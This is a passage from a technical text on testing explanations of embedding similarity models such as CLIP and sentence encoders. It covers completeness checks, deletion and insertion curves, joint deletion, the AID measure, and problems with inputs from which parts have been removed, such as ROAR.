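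Tables for different layers divide up the same score, but the choice of layer can change the explanation a good deal. In one S-MPNet example, the word "poorly" lowered the score in the tables for layers 7 and 11 but not in the table for the output layer. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38 percent of the entries at layer 11 were negative, while 95 percent of those at the output layer were positive.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee that each entry is accurate, because an entry that is too high can cancel one that is too low. A tester should therefore double N and check whether the entries change. A tester should also look at the largest gaps in a collection, since an average gap of 0.005 with an equally large standard deviation means that some pairs could have much larger gaps.

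### What a pair table costs

Computing one score takes one forward pass per input. BiLRP adds a backward pass for each coordinate of each embedding, or 2h passes for two embeddings with h coordinates each. That is 1,536 passes for a text encoder with 768 coordinates, a common size. Integrated Jacobians need the derivatives of every coordinate at every point on the line, so they take 76,800 backward passes with 50 steps and about 1.5 million with 1,000 steps. Software can run many of these passes together, and starting from a deep layer shortens each one.

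Storing every entry of A would also cause memory problems, because two texts of twelve tokens with 768 numbers per token have about 85 million pairs of numbers. The program can avoid storing most of these by adding up each token's contributions to each coordinate before it multiplies the two sides, so the final table needs only 144 entries. A search service could also compute a document's half of the calculation once and reuse it, because that half doesn't involve the query.

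Some ways of reducing BiLRP's computation change the score being explained. Eberle and colleagues built a similarity model on the last feature layer of VGG-16, an image classification network. For their images of 128 by 128 pixels, that layer has 512 maps of 4 by 4 values, or 8,192 coordinates. To reduce the computation, they added a random projection that compresses these to 100 coordinates. They found the explanations detailed enough, and random projections tend to preserve dot products approximately. But BiLRP then divides up the dot product of the compressed embeddings. A tester who wants to explain the original score should compare the sum of the contributions with that score too, because a comparison with the compressed score alone can't detect what the compression changed.

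### Why the strongest pairs are not enough

Few users will read a table with 144 entries, so most displays show only the strongest few. To test how much of the score these account for, Möller and colleagues sorted each table's entries by size, ignoring sign, and added them up from the largest down. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5 percent of entries added up to 77 percent of the score on average. The standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for some pairs the sum of the top entries was far from the score.

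The spread is so large because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, a score of 0.5 might be the sum of the entries 1.0, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.3. The largest entry by magnitude is 200 percent of the score, the largest two sum to 80 percent, and the largest three sum to 160 percent. Displays showing only the largest one, two or three entries would therefore give different impressions of how the score arose. Some of the spread may also come from pairs with scores near zero, where even small entries are large percentages of the score.

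Möller and colleagues needed at least 78 percent of all entries to bring the standard deviation below 5 percent, and 92 percent to bring it below 2 percent. For two texts of twelve tokens, 5 percent of the entries is about seven and 78 percent is about 112. The guarantee therefore applies to the full table, not to a short list taken from it. The thinned-out table that linked "dog" to "Hund" and "kitten" to "Katze" has the same limitation. A display can easily make up for this by showing the total of the entries it leaves out, preferably with separate totals for positive and negative ones.

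Other ways of tidying a table can also change its total. Encoders often split a word into several tokens. If "air" and "fare" contribute 3 and 1, the word "airfare" contributes 4. For an analysis of parts of speech, Möller and colleagues averaged token values instead of adding them, which would give 2. Averaging is reasonable for comparing nouns with verbs because it keeps long words from counting more, but the word values no longer add up to the score. Heat maps that set negative values to zero have the same problem.

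### An exact account of a different model

The four-score expression D equals the similarity score only if the scores with reference inputs vanish or cancel. Möller and colleagues made sure that they vanish by changing the model. They subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding, so that the reference itself lands on the zero vector and has a dot product of zero with everything. For an original encoder f′ used on both sides, with the same reference r, the new score is:

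(f′(x) − f′(r)) · (f′(y) − f′(r))

Multiplying this out gives the same four terms as D, computed from the original embeddings, so the shift makes D the new model's score by definition. The new model has to use the dot product, because the cosine would require dividing the reference's embedding by its length, which is zero.

A shifted dot product can rank texts differently from the original cosine, so they trained the changed models for five epochs on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They then compared them with unshifted models trained on the same pairs, using the Spearman correlation between scores and ratings, multiplied by 100. The best shifted model, based on S-MPNet, reached 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the unshifted version. The drop was larger for RoBERTa, which had no earlier training as a sentence encoder, from 86.1 unshifted to 77.7 shifted. These figures use the cosine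 of the embeddings. With the dot product, which the pair matrix adds up to, S-MPNet reached 82.6 shifted and 83.9 unshifted.

Möller and colleagues consider the loss modest. That is reasonable for someone willing to deploy the shifted model, since the explanation then applies to the model in use. But it would be a mistake to use the shifted copy to explain a search engine that runs on the original weights, because two models can match human ratings equally well and rely on different words. Möller and colleagues give examples of models whose overall scores agree but whose attributions differ for the same sentences. They list the need to retrain as the method's most important limitation.

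### When blank inputs have scores of their own

The CLIP version leaves the model as it is and assumes that a black image and a row of padding tokens have scores near zero with everything. The pair matrix still adds up to D. If the assumption is wrong, however, D differs from the similarity score. Here is an invented example:

- the real image with the real caption: 0.30
- the black image with the real caption: 0.18
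- the real image with the padding: 0.17
- the black image with the padding: 0.20

D is 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.15, so a perfectly computed matrix accounts for only half of the score. The other half is what remains of the two blanks' score of 0.20 after subtracting 0.03 for putting in only the image and 0.02 for putting in only the caption. Increasing N won't recover it, because it isn't a numerical error. The matrix accounts only for the additional effect of having both the image and the caption.

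A tester should therefore compute two gaps. The gap between the matrix's sum and D shows whether N is large enough, and the gap between the matrix's sum and the actual score shows how much of the score the matrix leaves out. Even a small second gap doesn't prove that the blanks are neutral, because the reference scores can cancel. For example, if the real pair scores 0.30, each mixed pair 0.20 and the two blanks 0.40, D is 0.30, even though all three pairs containing a blank have substantial scores.

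Moeller and colleagues don't report measured values for the reference scores of the CLIP models they study, so we don't know how much of those models' scores their matrices account for. Measuring the reference scores would require only the embeddings of one black image and one row of padding, plus three more dot products per pair.

The problem is smaller when explaining why one document ranks above another. If both documents have the same reference, the scores s(x, q) and s(r, q) appear in both calculations and cancel. The difference between the two matrices then adds up to the first document's lead over the second, minus the lead it would have had with a blank query.

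The reference affects the individual entries too. In the flights example, suppose each padding token has the vector (0, 1, 0) instead of zeros, so that a blank text looks slightly like one about flights. Subtracting it from every word gives this table:

| | low-cost | airfare | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cheap** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **flights** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Paris** | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The entries add up to 1.5, as do the four reference-based terms (4.5 − 6 − 6 + 9), so the matrix passes the check against D. But the entry for "flights" and "airfare" has dropped from 4 to 1, and "cheap" and "low-cost" are now the strongest pair. The encoder and the two texts are the same, but the table now measures what these words add compared with text that is already partly about flights.

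A black reference image raises a similar difficulty. Every entry contains the factor x_i − r_i, so in a matrix computed for the pixels, a black pixel always gets zero. If the caption says "a black cat", the cat's fur gets no credit for the match. Starting from a deeper layer avoids the exact zero, because the vectors there also depend on the surrounding pixels, but a black image may still be a poor neutral reference for that caption.

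### A table can add up and still be wrong

Here is a method that passes the completeness check on every model and every pair of inputs. Compute the score, divide it by the number of entries, and write the result in each one. For "cheap flights Paris" and "low-cost airfare Rome", it puts 0.5 in all nine entries:

| | low-cost | airfare | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cheap** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **flights** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
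| **Paris** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total is 4.5 and the gap is zero, which is smaller than the gap integrated Jacobians leave on a real encoder. Yet the table shows a positive contribution for "Paris" and "Rome" when they lower the score, and a link between "cheap" and "Rome" when there is none. Completeness puts only one condition on the nine numbers, so infinitely many tables satisfy it.

We could also require the total for each word to be correct. This would rule out the flat table, but not a table that links the wrong words, as the two tables for the dog and kitten sentences showed.

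Möller and colleagues argue that because their matrix adds up to the score exactly, its attributions are "provably correct" and therefore faithful. The equality alone can't show this, since the flat table also adds up to the score. Their method has further support because its entries come from the encoder's own derivatives. But those derivatives determine the table only after someone has chosen a reference, a path and a layer, and the choices of reference and layer changed the results above. In the more cautious 2024 paper on CLIP, Moeller and colleagues cite proofs that attribution methods have fundamental limits and write that their attributions should not count as guaranteed to be faithful.

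Vasileiou and Eberle treat the link between conservation and quality as partly empirical. Their repaired BiLRP conserves relevance better than Hessian × Product, and it also did better when they restored tokens in order of importance. But any table with a positive total can be made to add up to the score by multiplying all its entries by the same number. If Hessian × Product adds up to 3 for a score of 4.5, multiplying every entry by 1.5 corrects the total without changing the order of the tokens, so the restoration test would give the same result. BiLRP's improvement on that test must therefore come from how the repairs redistribute relevance among the tokens.

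A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If a method's entries are supposed to add up to the score and they don't, then either the calculation is too coarse, part of the score lies outside the table, or the code has a bug. To catch a table like the flat one, a tester has to compare it with something other than the total, such as the change in the score when a word is removed. The flat table's "flights" row adds up to 1.5, so removing that word should lower the score by 1.5, but the score falls by 4.

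## Removing and restoring the parts ranked highest

Removing "flights" showed that the flat table was wrong, because the score fell by 4 instead of the predicted 1.5. A deletion test applies the same check to a whole ranking. If an explanation ranks an input's parts correctly, removing them from the top down should make the score fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the parts in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Both tests need only the encoder's scores, so a tester can use them to compare explanations produced by very different methods.

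### The procedure with one input unchanged

The simplest version leaves the partner alone and changes only the other input:

1. Embed the partner once and keep the result.
2. Rank the parts of the other input from the highest contribution to the lowest.
3. Remove the highest-ranked part, embed what is left, and record the new score.
4. Repeat until every part is gone.
5. Calculate the area under the curve of recorded scores.
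6. Do the same for many random orders and compare the areas.

With scores s₀, s₁, …, s_n after 0, 1, …, n removals, the area is:

area = (1/n) × Σ over t from 1 to n of (s_{t−1} + s_t) / 2

In the flights example, "flights" contributes 4 to the dot product with the Rome document, "cheap" contributes 1 and "Paris" contributes −0.5.

| Order of removal | Start | One word gone | Two gone | All gone | Area |
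|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flights, cheap, Paris (true order) | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Paris, cheap, flights (reverse order) | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.75 |
| average of all six orders | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

A low area is good in a deletion test, but 0.75 means little until we know that random orders average 2.25. Even then, for a three-word query, one random order in six is the true order, so a perfect result could easily be luck. This is much less likely with longer inputs. It still helps to report the share of random orders that did at least as well as the explanation, because their average doesn't show how much they vary.

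For insertion, a high area is good. Restoring "flights", "cheap" and "Paris" in turn gives scores of 0, 4, 5 and 4.5, for an area of 3.75. Deleting the words in reverse order goes through the same partial queries backwards. In this example, the deletion and insertion areas for any order add up to 4.5, so the two tests always agree. With a real encoder they can disagree because the parts affect the score in combination, which is also why sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree.

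Neither test measures whether the contributions are the right size. An attribution of 3.0 for "cheap", 3.1 for "flights" and 2.9 for "Paris" gets the same perfect area as the correct attribution, so checking the sizes also requires a measure such as infidelity.

If the score is a cosine, it is also undefined at the last step, because removing all three words leaves the query with a zero embedding. The tester can stop one word earlier or use the dot product instead. Real encoders usually avoid this problem by giving padding or a black image a nonzero embedding. The curve then ends at the blank input's score, which may be well above or below zero.

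### Deletion and insertion on CLIP

Moeller and colleagues ran these tests on CLIP models using Coco, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They removed or restored image patches with the caption unchanged, then caption tokens with the image unchanged. They compared integrated Jacobians with four alternatives and a random order.

Two of the alternatives multiply the vectors of image patches and caption tokens directly. One uses vectors from the output layer, like the token alignments discussed earlier, and the other uses vectors from the second-to-last layer. Interaction-CAM is the single-point special case of integrated Jacobians. InteractionLIME fits a simpler model to the scores of randomly masked inputs. These are the areas for a model trained on the LAION dataset and then tuned on Coco:

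| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Caption deletion (lower is better) | Caption insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.9 | 113.4 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.4 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Matching second-to-last-layer vectors | 88.9 | 87.5 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.4 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Matching output vectors | 101.4 | 69.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
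| Random order | 85.0 | 85.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The areas depend on the number of steps and the scale of the scores, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

On images, integrated Jacobians clearly beat the random order, with a deletion area about 22 percent lower. No other method came close. Matching output vectors did much worse than random on both image tests, which suggests that the patches it ranked highest mattered less than average or even lowered the score. Without the random order in the table, a reader might have taken it for a weaker method that still partly worked. This result also supports the earlier warning that matched final-layer vectors can misrepresent which parts of the input raised the score.

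Interaction-CAM performs poorly on images, so the full method's advantage must come from its fifty points and its choice of references.

InteractionLIME was the best method on captions but barely better than random on images. Moeller and colleagues suspect this is because images have more parts. InteractionLIME fitted its simpler model to 1,000 masked samples, which may be enough for a caption of about ten tokens but not for an image of about 200 patches. The researchers also had to write their own version because the original code wasn't available, and they found its settings hard to tune, so the image result may reflect their version rather than the method.

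The original OpenAI CLIP model showed a similar pattern. The image deletion area was 16.3 for integrated Jacobians, 20.5 for random order, and between 20.3 and 24.0 for the other methods. On caption deletion, integrated Jacobians and InteractionLIME were nearly equal, at 1.06 and 1.07. The table doesn't report how much the results vary between pairs, so such small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. We also can't infer from these results how the methods would perform on text embedding models built on large language models, which often embed whole documents rather than short captions.

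The steep fall in the score shows that Moeller and colleagues' method finds patches that matter to the score with this caption. They take the fall as evidence that the method identifies the most relevant interactions between image and caption, but the test doesn't show this, because a patch can matter even if the explanation hasn't linked it to the right word.

### Parts that raise the score and parts that lower it

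A ranking can run from the most positive contribution to the most negative, or from the largest to the smallest regardless of sign. The choice matters when large contributions have opposite signs. If "Paris" contributed −2 instead of −0.5, ranking by size would put it second, and removing it would raise the score, even though removing the highest-ranked parts is supposed to lower the score if the explanation is good.

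Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, run separate deletion tests for the pixels that bring two items closer and the pixels that push them apart. Their method randomly masks parts of one image and measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each masked version to a reference item. It then combines the masks that gave the largest and smallest distances into a map of both kinds of pixels. One test started by removing the pixels that bring the items closer, and the other started with those that push them apart. They compared both with removing pixels in a random order.

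One of the two image pairs tested was a bee and another bee. Removing the most bee-like pixels first raised the distance almost to its maximum by the time 15 percent of the image was gone. Removing pixels at random changed the distance little until about 55 percent was gone. When the pixels that push the images apart were removed first, the distance changed only in the last 5 percent.

The bee and the fly gave a different result. Removing the least fly-like pixels first brought the bee image much closer to the fly, but removing the most fly-like pixels first had no more effect than removing pixels at random. Meijer and Bos explain that the model was already confident that the image showed a bee and not a fly, so the distance could hardly grow. That seems right, and it means that a flat deletion curve isn't always evidence against an explanation, because the score may already be near its limit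 in the direction being tested.

These tests are weak evidence that the method explains embedding models well. They used few pairs, and the "embeddings" were the 1,000 class scores of an image classifier. Meijer and Bos also applied the method to CLIP but judged those maps only by eye.

They also report an average sensitivity of 0.06 for the bee and fly and 0.04 for the two bees. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes, relative to its original size, when they add a little noise to the image. The low values show that the maps are stable but not that they are faithful, since a map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would also be perfectly stable.

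The random masks are a separate source of instability. Across runs with different masks, the average standard deviation per pixel for the bee and fly was 0.139 with 100 masks and 0.031 with 2,000. A deletion test on a map made from too few masks partly measures this noise, so a tester should check that the map is stable across runs before attributing a bad result to the method.

### Thresholds and accuracy in face verification

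Two studies have adapted the tests to the match decisions of face verification systems. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, count how many pixels they must change to reverse the decision. Fewer pixels means a better score on both tests. For deletion, they replace the highest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value until the cosine falls below the threshold, and report the share of pixels removed. For insertion, they start from a plain image and add pixels until the cosine rises above the threshold.

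They tested their own method, S-RISE, on a face recognition model using 50 triplets, each with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Like the Distance Explainer, S-RISE builds its maps from random masks.

| Random masks | Share removed (deletion) | Share added (insertion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.447 | 0.358 |
| 100 | 0.262 | 0.198 |
| 500 | 0.207 | 0.146 |
| 1,000 | 0.208 | 0.138 |

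The results improve with more masks and then level off, so about 500 to 1,000 masks seem to be enough here. The table doesn't compare the maps with a random pixel order or another method, so we can't tell whether they are good. If a map just highlighted the middle of every face, removing the 21 percent of pixels it ranked highest might also reverse the decision.

The threshold measure ignores the rest of the curve, so it can rank two maps differently from the area. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and two maps give these scores:

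| Pixels removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Map B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The decision reverses after 20 percent with map B and only after 30 percent with map A. But the area over this range is lower for map A (0.57) than for map B (0.64), so map A is better by that measure. The crossing point is more relevant to a traveller who wants to know what the decision at the gate depended on. The area is the better choice for studying what affects the score, because it uses every recorded score.

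Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, mask the most important pixels throughout a dataset, a few percent at a time, and measure the model's accuracy after each step. They then compute the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area is meant to indicate a better explanation.

A more serious problem is that this measure depends on the correct answers. Suppose the model wrongly matches two strangers because they wear similar glasses, and the map correctly highlights the glasses. Removing them fixes the mistake, which raises the accuracy and so counts against the map. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct answers is meant to prevent this. The tester could avoid the problem by measuring how often the model's decision changes from its original one.

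Lu and colleagues note that a face-matching system will accept two unrelated faces as a match if both are masked, so they mask only one image at a time when they create their maps. Their description of the accuracy test does not include this safeguard. If the test masks both photographs, some of the fall in accuracy could come from the model accepting strangers as matches because large parts of both faces are blank.

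### Why one-sided tests can't check the links

Leaving one input unchanged avoids that complication, but it also limits what the test can find out about a pair attribution. Take the correct table for the flights example, multiply each word's row total by each word's column total, and divide by 4.5:

| | low-cost | airfare | Rome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cheap** | 0.22 | 0.89 | −0.11 | 1 |
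| **flights** | 0.89 | 3.56 | −0.44 | 4 |
| **Paris** | −0.11 | −0.44 | 0.06 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The entries add up to the score, so the table passes the completeness check. The total for each word is also correct. If we remove any set of query words and leave the document unchanged, the score changes by exactly the sum of their row totals. The same holds for document words and column totals, so the table passes every test that removes words from only one side.

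Yet most of its links are wrong. It gives "cheap" and "airfare" 0.89 when the true value is 0, and "cheap" and "low-cost" only 0.22 when the true value is 1. It also shows "Paris" and "Rome" as a slight match.

To test a link, the tester has to remove one part from each input, first separately and then together. The joint deletion effect of part i of input a and part j of input b is:

s(a, b) − s(a without i, b) − s(a, b without j) + s(a without i, b without j)

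For "cheap" and "airfare", the four scores are 4.5 with everything present, 3.5 without "cheap", 0.5 without "airfare", and −0.5 without either. The effect is 4.5 − 3.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. The effect is 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 for "flights" and "airfare", and 4.5 − 5 − 5 + 5 = −0.5 for "Paris" and "Rome". Across all nine pairs, the mean squared difference from these effects is 0 for the correct table and 0.35 for the multiplied table.

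Removing both parts and measuring how far the score falls can miss an interaction between them. For the two garments with the special button, suppose the score is 0.9 when both buttons are visible, 0.5 when we mask only one, and 0.9 when we mask both. Masking both doesn't lower the score, but the joint deletion effect is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the model is comparing the buttons.

Joint deletion is cheap for a dual encoder because the formula factorises:

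joint effect = (f(a) − f(a without i)) · (g(b) − g(b without j))

The tester only needs to embed the two complete inputs and each input with one part removed at a time. For two texts of twelve tokens, 26 embeddings are enough to test all 144 token pairs. The many dot products that remain take very little compute.

The effects depend on which score is used. With the cosine, the effect for "cheap" and "airfare" is 0.80 − 0.68 − 0.18 − 0.20, or about −0.26, because removing a word also changes the length of the embedding. A joint deletion test of a table that divides up the dot product should therefore use the dot product.

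Removing one part from each side can also miss parts that duplicate each other. Suppose a query contains both "flights" and "airfares", and the encoder uses only the larger of their values on the flight coordinate. If the values are equal, removing either word leaves the embedding unchanged, so each has a joint effect of zero with every word in the document. The two words together might still account for most of the score. To detect this, the tester has to remove groups of parts as well.

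### Extending the curves to interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, extend deletion and insertion to groups of parts from both inputs. Their own method, FIxLIP, gives a number to each token and each pair of tokens, including pairs within the same input, by fitting them to the scores of randomly masked inputs. The explanation can then predict the score for any set M of tokens that the tester keeps:

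predicted score(M) = constant + the numbers for the tokens in M + the numbers for the pairs in M

A single ranking isn't enough here because the value of keeping a token depends on which others are present. For each size k, the tester instead uses the explanation to find the k tokens with the highest predicted score and the k tokens with the lowest. The encoder then scores both sets, and the measure adds up the differences:

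AID = Σ over k of [ s(predicted highest set of size k) − s(predicted lowest set of size k) ]

AID stands for the area between the insertion and deletion curves. Higher values are better, and random choices give zero on average. For an attribution with no pair values, the sets are the top k and bottom k tokens, so the measure reduces to ordinary insertion and deletion.

The six words of the flights example show what the pairs add. The table below gives the encoder's actual scores for the sets chosen using three explanations. The second explanation contains only the correct total for each word.

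| Words kept | Highest set (all three) | Lowest set, correct table | Lowest set, word totals only | Lowest set, multiplied table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **AID** | | **19** | **18** | **18** |

With four words left, the word totals keep "Paris", "Rome", "cheap" and "low-cost", for a score of 0.5. The correct table gets a better result, −0.5, by keeping "Paris", "Rome", "cheap" and "flights", which leaves "cheap" and "flights" without counterparts. The multiplied table does worse elsewhere because it shows "flights" and "Rome" lowering the score when their product is zero.

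AID can therefore detect wrong links, which one-sided deletion can't. But the difference between 19 and 18 is small considering how wrong the multiplied table is. Most of the total comes from finding the strongest words, so joint deletion is a more sensitive test of the links.

Baniecki and colleagues give an example of the same effect in CLIP. Their method masks the faces of a smiling man and child in a photograph but keeps the words "man", "child" and "smiling" in the caption, which lowers the similarity below that of a completely masked pair. A ranking without interactions keeps the word "restaurant", and the similarity stays near average.

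The comparison used the 1,000 COCO pairs with the highest similarity scores, with each curve rescaled so that the original pair was at 100 percent and the completely masked pair at zero. FIxLIP had the best curves. It found tokens whose removal sharply lowered the similarity, and also tokens whose removal raised it, which the gradient-based methods failed to do. It was less faithful on models that divide the image into more patches. Finding the exact best and worst sets of tokens would take far too long, so the sets were built one token at a time, and some of the differences between methods may come from this shortcut.

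The method of Moeller and colleagues, which Baniecki and colleagues call XCLIP, was one of those that did badly. It did best in most of the one-sided tests but failed to rank sets of tokens from both inputs. Baniecki and colleagues think it failed because it covers only pairs of one image patch and one word, and leaves out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the same input. This is plausible, given that the pair matrix in the black-image example left out half of the score. Such a matrix may still rank the patches well for a complete caption, so the two results don't contradict each other.

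Their second measure checks predictions for random sets of tokens instead of extreme ones. They keep each token with probability p, draw 1,000 such sets for each pair, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores. The alternative methods reached correlations of about 0.5, which Baniecki and colleagues call unfaithful. FIxLIP did better, but it had an advantage because it is fitted to minimise the error on sets drawn this way. The results are more informative when p differs between fitting and testing. The version fitted with p = 0.7 predicted scores for sets drawn with p = 0.3 much better than the version fitted with p = 0.3 did for sets drawn with p = 0.7.

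The third measure, pointing game recognition, combines four pictures (for example, a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball) into one image and pairs it with a caption naming one to four of them. An explanation gets credit for positive links between a word and the picture it names, and for negative links between a word and the other pictures. The score is the share of total link strength that earns credit. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score for random explanations.

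| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (heat map) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (one number per token) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The methods that don't score pairs drop to near the random level because a single heat map can't show which word goes with which picture. XCLIP, which did badly on the curves, performs best among these methods when there are four objects.

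However, this measure assumes that the model links each word to the picture a person would choose, which is risky. In one example from Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest link joins the caption's word "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". If that link is real, a faithful explanation has to show it, but a pointing game would count it as a mistake. Joint deletion could show whether the link is real by comparing the similarity scores for the original pair, with the patch masked, with the word masked, and with both masked.

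## Separating the effect of a part from damage done by removing it

Masking the patch that contains the word "dollar" hides the word, but it also leaves a blank square in the photograph. If the similarity score falls, the encoder may have relied on the word, or it may handle photographs with blank squares badly. Every deletion and insertion test has this problem, because a sentence with holes or a half-black image is unlike the encoder's training data.

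Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be for an image classifier. Their network classified 76.68 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

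In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the objection needs a stronger argument. For one trained model, they point out, the cause of the fall is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. But readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. A tester explains its output by replacing the word with a placeholder called the mask token. The placeholder never occurs in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose the model gives "good" 0.9 and the placeholder 0.5, so the importance of "good" is 0.4. Another training run might give the placeholder 0.8, and the importance would drop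 to 0.1 even though the model had learned the same thing about "good".

### What removal does to an embedding

Removing a word changes the embedding's length, and with it the cosine. It also shortens the text, which matters for encoders that average their token vectors.

Suppose the toy encoder averages its word vectors instead of adding them. The dot product of "cheap flights Paris" with the Rome document is then 0.5, of which "cheap" contributes 0.11. Deleting "cheap" raises the score to 0.58 instead of lowering it, because the weight of "flights" in the average rises from a third to a half. If we replace "cheap" with a zero vector and still divide by three, the score falls to 0.39, which correctly removes only the 0.11 that "cheap" contributed.

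An encoder may also give damaged inputs similar embeddings. If it was never trained on texts with gaps, it might move all of them towards one region of the embedding space, where any two have a high cosine. The face-matching system that accepts two strangers once both faces are masked may be an example. The version of the toy encoder that adds word vectors can show how this would affect a test. We give it a fourth coordinate that is zero for every word and increases by 3 for each gap left by a removed word.

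| Removed | Cosine if gaps have no effect | Cosine if gaps add to the fourth coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Paris" | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| "flights" | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "flights" and "airfare" | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Removing "Paris" should raise the cosine but now lowers it, because the gap adds length to the query's vector in a direction that the document lacks. Removing both "flights" and "airfare" takes away most of what the texts share, yet the cosine rises above its original value because both texts now have a gap. In joint deletion with the dot product, the two gaps add 3 × 3 = 9 to the effect of every word pair, so "Paris" and "Rome" get 8.5 instead of −0.5.

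This encoder is invented, so it shows only that such errors are possible. A tester can check a real encoder for the problem by removing the same share of words from a few hundred unrelated texts and seeing whether their average pairwise cosine similarity rises.

### Ways of taking a part out

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words from test sentences and measured how often two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, still classified the sentences correctly. Each way of removing words relies on a different assumption:

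| Method | What happens to the removed word | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | The other tokens can no longer draw on it | The encoder copes with missing positions |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its place | The encoder treats the placeholder as missing text |
| Cutting out | The text closes up | Text length and word positions don't matter |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros takes its place | Zeros carry no information |
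| Marginalizing | A language model proposes words, and the tester averages over them | The proposed words are neutral |

Attention masking and the mask token kept accuracy highest. For BERT on film-review sentences, the zero vector did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural sentences. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the inputs were unfamiliar to the model, but marginalizing may also lower accuracy by changing a sentence's meaning, for example when a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull".

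For images, testers usually black out a region, fill it with the average colour, or blur it. Blurring avoids hard edges, but it preserves colour and rough shape. If a model matches a necklace to a ring because both are golden, blurring the necklace will hardly change the score, so the necklace will wrongly appear unimportant.

Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the model on incomplete texts too, adding a copy of every text with a random selection of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

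Training on incomplete texts also changed the faithfulness scores. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a search through random sets of words found sets with an average sufficiency (lower is better) of −1.5 points for the ordinary model, meaning it was slightly more confident when given only those words than when given the full input. For the model trained on incomplete texts, the best average the same search reached was 15.4. Much of the ordinary model's better score seems to have come from erratic behaviour on fragments.

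The drawback is that the test then applies to a different model, as it does with the shifted encoders that Möller and colleagues trained. A search service that deployed the new model would have to embed its whole collection again.

### Retraining without the removed parts

Hooker and colleagues had earlier proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR, that uses retraining only for evaluation:

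1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the heat maps.

The study made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. The basic methods it tested, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

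ROAR avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining, but the new network isn't the one that the heat maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses a simple example to show why that doesn't follow. Suppose the correct label always equals the first of two coin flips, but a badly trained model relies on the second. A faithful map marks the second flip. After that flip is removed, a new network can still predict the label perfectly from the first, so the faithful map gets the worst possible result. A map that always marks the first flip gets the best possible result, even though it doesn't depend on the model.

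They also found the problem in practice. They took maps from several methods and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and using the largest nearby value improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce ROAR's faults.

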